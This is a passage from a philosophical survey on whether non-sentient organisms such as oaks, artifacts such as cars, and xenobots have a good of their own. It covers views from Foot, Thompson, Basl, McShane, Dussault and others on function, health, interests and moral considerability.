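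### Good in an oak and good for an oak

Even if an oak's life-form sets a standard, failing to meet it may not be the same as being worse off. Moosavi says that an unshorn sheep of the breed she imagined would be at a disadvantage but would not have a natural defect, since growing too much wool is what such sheep do. An organism can also meet the standard and be worse off. Peter Geach, who influenced this tradition, compared human virtues to bees' stings and noted that a bee may die by stinging, so although a working sting is good *in* a bee, using it is not obviously good *for* the bee.

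Unusual individuals raise a similar problem. Suppose one oak stands in waterlogged ground, where deep roots would rot, and survives because its roots have spread near the surface. If we judge it by how oaks in general live, it is defective, even though its shallow roots keep it alive. Moosavi criticises Foot and Thompson for getting such cases wrong. She would judge each organism by facts about that individual, including how it would behave in different circumstances. This is closer to what biocentrists need, because they want to know what is good for this particular oak. But it gives up Thompson's idea that the life-form sets the standard.

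Thompson's reliance on life-forms also has a surprising consequence for chance duplicates. He says that a molecule-for-molecule copy of a human being that lightning produces in a swamp has no ears and no brain, and is "not so much as alive" (quoted in Odenbaugh 2017, *Nothing in ethics makes sense except in the light of evolution?*). Presumably he would have to say the same about a chance duplicate of a flower. Basl denied that such a flower had a good of its own, but he could agree that it was alive. If life depends on belonging to a life-form in this way, "alive" no longer means what most people had in mind when they said that the oak differs from the car by being alive.

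### Odenbaugh's evolutionary criticism

Odenbaugh thinks naturalists can best explain what makes judgements about life-forms true by appealing to the history of natural or cultural selection, because it is the only good account we have of what a trait is *supposed* to do. But suppose that cultural selection favoured customs that helped one people wipe out its neighbours. By this standard, a group that inherited these customs but left its neighbours in peace would be malfunctioning, like a wolf that doesn't join in the hunt. So he thinks Foot's followers must either accept repugnant moral conclusions or base their standards on something science doesn't recognise. He calls the second choice a form of *vitalism*, after the old belief that living things contain a special force. Millum (2006) also argues that an evolutionary analysis of function explains more than Foot and Thompson's does, and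 that we should defer to it when the two conflict.

Biocentrists can ignore the part about repugnant moral conclusions, because they can believe that deep roots are good for oaks without believing that human morality has the same basis. But the charge of vitalism applies to them too, since they also need something that makes judgements about an oak's good true.

Foot had already distinguished the two kinds of function. Whether a feature is an adaptation depends on the history of the species, whereas its function, in her sense, is the part it plays in the lives of individuals at a certain time. Her defenders Micah Lott and John Hacker-Wright argue that evolutionary biologists themselves rely on judgements about life-forms. Before we can ask why bobcats breed in spring, we have to recognise certain animals as bobcats and some of what they do as breeding. Natural selection may explain how they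 came to breed in spring, but it is not what makes breeding part of their way of life.

Odenbaugh replies that such judgements needn't be true just because biologists presuppose them. Daniel Dennett describes a "design stance", in which we treat living things as if they had purposes because this helps us understand them. Perhaps biologists need this stance, but it could still be a useful fiction.

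Moosavi agrees with Lott and Hacker-Wright that Foot's standards aren't simply standards of evolutionary success. But she thinks Lott and Hacker-Wright still have to show what makes these standards part of nature, which they can't do without attending to biology. One of Foot's examples suggests Moosavi is right. Foot said that a peacock's bright tail plays a part in its life, by attracting mates, and that the blue patch on a blue tit's head does not. Ornithologists had reported in 1998 that the patch reflects ultraviolet light, which blue tits can see, and that it affects their choice of mates. We need research even to find out which features play a part in a bird's life.

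"Vitalism" is a slightly unfair word, since Thompson doesn't believe in a special force. Nahas and Sachs point out that some people who look for a scientifically respectable account of purposes may want a concept that helps biologists do research, while others may want to know how minds fit into the natural world. Thompson's life-forms could be useful for describing organisms even if they were useless for explaining evolution. But neither kind of usefulness would settle whether an oak is really worse off without water, which is what a biocentrist wants to know.

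### Can the explanation stop at life?

Followers of Foot and Thompson reject Basl and Sandler's demand more openly than Moosavi does. They can say that no further feature is needed to explain why being alive gives an organism a good. On their view, seeing that an oak is healing a wound, and not merely that some wood is changing shape, already involves applying a standard for how an oak should be. They can add that every explanation has to stop somewhere, and that the way we describe living things gives them a reason to stop here that doesn't depend on wanting to exclude artifacts such as can openers.

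Whether this explanation can stop at life depends on what "alive" means. If being alive includes being able to do well or badly in one's own right, then living things have a good of their own, but a follower of Singer will deny that oaks are alive in this sense. She will say she calls an oak alive only because it has cells, takes in water, grows and reproduces. Everyone agrees that oaks are alive in that sense, but it is then reasonable to ask why growing and reproducing should make it possible for an oak to be worse off.

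Thompson's best reply is that a follower of Singer can't describe even growth without the standard she claims to do without. An oak twig that gets longer is growing. A twig that swells into a gall because of an insect's chemicals also gets bigger, but we don't count this as part of how an oak develops. To tell these apart, we seem to need some idea of what oaks are meant to become. But a mechanic also needs a standard to tell an idling engine from a misfiring one, and nobody concludes that the engine is better off idling. Thompson can say that the engine's standard comes from us and the oak's doesn't. The follower of Singer could accept that we don't decide what counts as a healthy oak and still ask why being healthy is any better for the oak.

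## What follows if no relevant difference is found?

Suppose the search for a relevant difference fails for good. We still wouldn't know whether an oak has a good of its own. We would have reason to accept the last of these three claims, but they can't all be true, and the failed search doesn't tell us which of the other two to give up:

- An oak has a good of its own.
- A car does not.
- No relevant difference separates the oak from the car.

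Biocentrists are confident that the oak has a good of its own and that the car does not, so they conclude that there must be a relevant difference, even if nobody has found it yet. Basl and Sandler believe that the oak has a good and that there is no relevant difference between it and the car, so they conclude that the car has one too. Sentientists such as Feinberg, who raised the comparison with cars early on, are sure that the car has no good and conclude that the oak has none either.

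Basl and Sandler considered every plausible distinction they knew of or could think of, but they don't say that their search was exhaustive, and they may have missed one. Their conclusion is also conditional: if the etiological account is true, we ought to accept that artifacts have a good of their own.

### Accepting that a car can be harmed

They don't find this conclusion attractive, but they see only two possibilities. If selection processes give things their ends, then cars have a good of their own. If not, we have "nothing but speculation and arbitrary claims" about what is good for a maple. They think the first possibility is easier to accept, partly because a thing can have a good without our having to take it into account.

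The example of cars left to rust after human beings have died out rules out the explanation that rust is bad only because it inconveniences somebody. But a person who thinks that cars can't be harmed will agree that rust makes an abandoned car a worse car, and deny only that the car is worse *off*. McShane says we need to work out what we assume about a thing when we say that damage to it is also a harm, and the example of the rusting car doesn't help with that.

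The warning about arbitrary claims also doesn't apply to sentientists. They think nothing is good for a maple, so they don't need a principled account of what is good for one.

### The same conclusion as a reductio

Sentientists think it absurd that a car could have a good of its own, and they take this to refute the reasoning used to show that an oak has one. Moosavi notes that Antoine Dussault has named this argument the *reductio ad artificium*. Steve Sapontzis gave a version of it in 1987. He observed that we speak of both plants and artifacts as having needs and benefiting when they are met, but that we usually reserve the word "interests" for the people and animals who gain or lose as a result. A tractor needs oil to run efficiently and wheat needs water to flourish, but meeting these needs is in the farmer's interest, not the tractor's or the wheat's. If a marsh needs protection from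 developers, the interests at stake are those of the birds and other animals that live there.

In all these examples somebody else benefits, so it is easy to overlook the plant. Weeds are a problem for Sapontzis, as they were for Feinberg. Basl (2014), in *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)*, points out that weedkiller is useful to us precisely because it is bad for weeds, so "bad for the weeds" can't just mean "bad for us". Basl admits that this isn't decisive, since the way we talk is only a starting point. Sapontzis could answer that weedkiller is bad for weeds only in the sense that it stops them from growing, as sugar in the tank stops a tractor from running.

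The reductio also establishes less than sentientists want. At most it refutes one argument that the oak has a good of its own, which doesn't show that the oak lacks one. Sentientists still have to argue that nothing else could give the oak a good.

### McShane's five claims

McShane's list of the remaining options shows how much room there is between Basl's view and the sentientist's. She argues that an organism's selection history is a poor guide to what is good for it. Anyone who agrees has to reject at least one of these claims, which appear here in slightly simpler words:

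1. The etiological account is the best account of functions.
2. The kind of organisation that matters for interests is having parts with functions.
3. Having a good of one's own is a matter of being organised towards ends in some way.
4. What marks out the things that have biological interests is that they have a good *of their own*.
5. Organisms that feel nothing do have interests.

The first claim on the list is the easiest for a biocentrist to give up. She could replace the etiological account with the one John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter proposed in 1987, which says that a part's function is whatever it does that increases the organism's chances of surviving and reproducing in future. This solves the problem of the plant whose pores suited a climate that no longer exists. But McShane objects that the account still treats successful reproduction as good for a plant, even when making seeds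 kills the plant. Holm gives up the second claim because he bases interests on self-maintenance, and he accepts that flames have interests.

Hardly anyone has tried giving up the third claim. McShane thinks biocentrists settled on ends because they started with human beings, who clearly have interests, and asked what we share with plants but not with rocks. The answer seemed to be that people have aims and plants have something that resembles aims. Perhaps some other similarity explains why plants have a good. McShane knows of no biocentrist who has pursued this idea, although she treats Attfield's view of trees as a partial exception. Without a much better understanding of what it is for anything to have a good, such an explanation is only a possibility.

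Giving up the fourth claim would remove the condition that was supposed to exclude cars. It might also weaken the idea that each individual counts separately.

The sentientist gives up the fifth claim. This means treating much ordinary talk about plants as false or metaphorical, so the sentientist must explain why so many people find it natural. McShane suggests that we may have a "biophilic cognitive bias", which makes living things stand out to us and leads us to see them as making an effort. Unlike a rock, a plant seems to be trying, as we do, to get enough to eat, stay safe and recover from injury. This bias would be similar to our tendencies to see intentions where there are none, to find purposes in chance events, and to exaggerate how much members of our own group have in common and how much outsiders differ from them.

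If this is right, it helps the sentientist more than it helps Basl. It would explain why an oak and a car seem so different even if neither has a good of its own, and it casts doubt on our conviction about the oak but not on our conviction about the car. But McShane offers it only as a possibility and cites no experiments that test it. Even if we have such a bias, oaks might still have a good of their own, since people can be biased towards something true. A biocentrist can also suggest an opposing bias and say that conscious creatures might well overrate consciousness. Goodpaster thought it parochial to make consciousness the test of having interests.

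### The last woman and her machines

Basl agrees with biocentrists that an oak has interests. Unlike them, he argues that those interests don't matter morally, and he makes his case by comparing organisms with machines.

In 1973 Richard Routley asked readers to imagine that the last man on Earth destroys every living thing he can before he dies. Routley expected them to agree that this would be wrong, although no other person would be left to suffer from it. Moosavi reports that Basl adapted the case in his 2019 book. His last woman on Earth is deciding whether to shut down or destroy her remaining artifacts before she dies. Basl thinks, and most readers will agree, that she has no obligation to spare them. We can set out his reasoning like this:

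1. The last woman does nothing wrong if she destroys her machines.
2. The machines have interests, because they are organised towards ends.
3. So interests that a thing has only because it is organised towards ends don't matter morally.
4. The interests of plants are of this kind.
5. Therefore the interests of plants don't matter morally either, and biocentrism is false.

Moosavi accepts that the woman has no obligation to her machines, but she sees two possible explanations. The machines may have interests that don't matter, as Basl thinks, or they may have no interests at all. Either way the woman would be free to smash them, so our judgement about her gives us no reason to prefer Basl's explanation. Moosavi thinks Basl has to say what makes these interests unimportant.

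Some interests may well carry no moral weight. Many people would say that a torturer's enjoyment is good for him but gives nobody any reason to help him. But we can explain why his enjoyment doesn't count, because he is enjoying someone else's pain. A computer's interest in staying dry isn't objectionable in this way.

In his 2014 paper, Basl gives two reasons for setting machines' interests aside. The first is that we normally use machines as their makers intended, so our interests rarely conflict with the machines' interests. Moosavi replies that we sometimes want to use a machine for something else. Basl himself mentions a driver who uses the brakes for their proper purpose but wears them out by braking too hard and too often.

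The second reason is that our psychological interests, which depend on what we want or care about, always take precedence. To support this, Basl imagines that biologists could learn something important about the origins of plant life by growing a million trees and then destroying them. He thinks this would be permissible, provided it had no harmful side effects. If so, a single legitimate interest in knowledge outweighs the interests of a million trees. Moosavi doesn't see why even our weakest whims should take precedence over a machine's interests, if it has any. And the case of the trees shows at most that their interests are easy to outweigh, whereas Basl needs them to count for nothing if there is to be nothing wrong with destroying a million trees out of boredom. Basl replies that in practice such an act would be wrong for many other reasons, so we needn't decide whether the trees' interests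 add to them. He also concedes that he has no thought experiment that would persuade someone who thinks the biologists should leave the trees alone.

Basl could say instead that interests matter only in beings that can mind what happens to them. This is a better explanation, but it is also what sentientists believe about morality. He and a follower of Singer would then agree about how we may treat oaks and cars, and disagree only about whether drought is bad for oaks and rust is bad for cars. McShane insists that this disagreement is real. She says a theory of what is good for things can be true or false even if it implies nothing about what we ought to do.

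One can also argue from plants to machines. Someone who agrees with Routley that the last man does wrong could argue that plants' interests matter, that machines have interests of the same kind, and that the last woman therefore does wrong too. Hardly anyone will accept that conclusion. A person who thinks the last man does wrong but the last woman does not has some evidence that plants and machines differ.

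The strength of this evidence depends on why the last man seems to do wrong. He destroys all of nature at once, and we may object because he is ending something ancient or beautiful, without thinking that he wrongs each plant. A fairer comparison would be the last woman pouring bleach down her sink. This kills many bacteria, which are as alive as an oak, and few people would think she owed it to the bacteria to stop.

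### Health without welfare

In 2018, Dussault sought a compromise, arguing that biocentrists should stop claiming that plants have interests or a welfare and say instead that plants have health.

Dussault was responding to the philosopher Wayne Sumner, who holds that welfare is about how well a life is going *for* the individual whose life it is. Sumner thinks that theories based on biological functions instead measure how good a specimen something is of its kind. Something can be a good specimen without its life going well for it. A woman might look back with pride on how fully she developed her talents and still wish she had spent more time enjoying herself. Dussault agrees with Sumner that functions don't determine welfare, but he thinks they determine something closer to health than to excellence.

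One of his examples is the salmon, which swims up the river where it hatched, spawns, and usually dies. A salmon with a faulty sense of direction might stay at sea, live longer and suffer less. If salmon can feel, the fault would be good for its welfare, but it would still be a defect in its health. Similarly, a person who never wants children might learn that she has a disease whose only effect is to make her sterile. The disease makes her less healthy, but her life may go better because of it.

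Basl uses nearly the same case but describes it differently. He imagines someone who chooses to impair her ability to have children. In his view, she frustrates one of her interests for the sake of a more important one. For Dussault, the choice need not reduce her welfare at all, because working reproductive organs are part of her health, and health contributes to her welfare only in some circumstances. Dussault's description seems more natural, because it is hard to believe that a woman who is delighted to be sterile has suffered even a small loss of welfare.

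On Dussault's proposal, "drought is bad for the oak" is literally true, because it means that drought is bad for the oak's health. Plant scientists can still call elms diseased without implying that elms have a welfare. Sentientists can accept this, since they don't deny that trees get diseases.

It is less clear that having health is enough to make something morally considerable, as biocentrists want. Dussault finds this plausible, since things can be beneficial or detrimental to whatever has health. He admits that a sentientist will reply that only benefits to welfare count, and he leaves the question open. He suggests that the answer depends on what makes it rational to care about a thing or respect it.

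Dussault explains health as the normal functioning of a thing's parts, and says that this notion of what is good for something applies to anything whose parts have functions, as a car's do. He deliberately sets the comparison with artifacts aside, but unless there is a relevant difference, a car in good repair would seem to be healthy in the same sense as an oak. This is a weaker claim than that the car has interests, and some people may not mind it, since mechanics already talk about healthy engines. But biocentrists who want the oak's health to matter morally would again have to explain why the engine's does not.

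### Computers and xenobots

Basl's 2014 paper was about the machines of its time, such as Apple's voice assistant Siri and IBM's question-answering computer Watson. He argued that these machines have interests if oaks do, but that these interests have no practical importance, so his readers could recycle their computers "with impunity."

Basl holds that a being has psychological interests only if it can have attitudes, such as liking or minding what it experiences. He saw no evidence that the machines of 2014 had any. Even if they did, he argued, nobody could find out what they liked or minded, and we can't be to blame for failing in duties we couldn't have known about. This excuse depends on what people can find out at a given time, so it doesn't automatically cover later machines. Basl said that things would change once people came close to creating artificial consciousness. A machine with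 attitudes would be morally considerable, and one with a mental life like ours would be our moral equal, whatever it was made of.

Sentientists and biocentrists can both accept that a thing could have a good of its own without being alive, since neither view rules out a conscious machine. They disagree about whether being alive is enough to give something, such as an oak, a good of its own.

In *Consider the Xenobot*, Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj (2026) argue, without appealing to consciousness, that some machines deserve moral consideration. Xenobots are tiny robots made of living cells. A computer program tests many shapes and refines those that perform a task best, and researchers then build the best designs from frog embryo stem cells. Xenobots can move through water, heal after damage, act in groups and make copies of themselves. It is debatable whether they are organisms. Bioethics Today's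 *Living robots* calls the question puzzling and notes that the cells survive only about a week.

Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj think that a xenobot meets many of the conditions that even strict environmental philosophers have set. They base their case mainly on Hunt's suggestion that merely existing is enough for moral considerability, which Goodpaster had rejected in 1980, and not on the xenobot's being alive. They also borrow Benjamin Hale's distinction between whether a thing counts at all and which facts about it we have to consider. On their view, a xenobot counts because it is a physical thing that exists, and we then have to consider everything it can do, including moving, healing and copying itself. They conclude that it would be wrong to stop a xenobot from doing these things without a good reason.

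This avoids having to decide whether xenobots are alive, but has the serious drawback of including rocks and can openers, which exist too. It also leaves out the step that biocentrists have found so hard to justify, from the fact that a xenobot heals itself to the claim that being unable to heal would be bad for it.

The example also gives little support to the case for ordinary machines. Xenobots are persuasive candidates largely because they are made of living cells, so a biocentrist could include them and still exclude laptops. Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj also describe Hoły-Łuczaj's earlier argument that physical artifacts have an interest in continuing to exist but digital ones do not, because a digital artifact has no physical integrity to damage. By that standard, a can opener would be morally considerable but the program that designed the xenobots would not.
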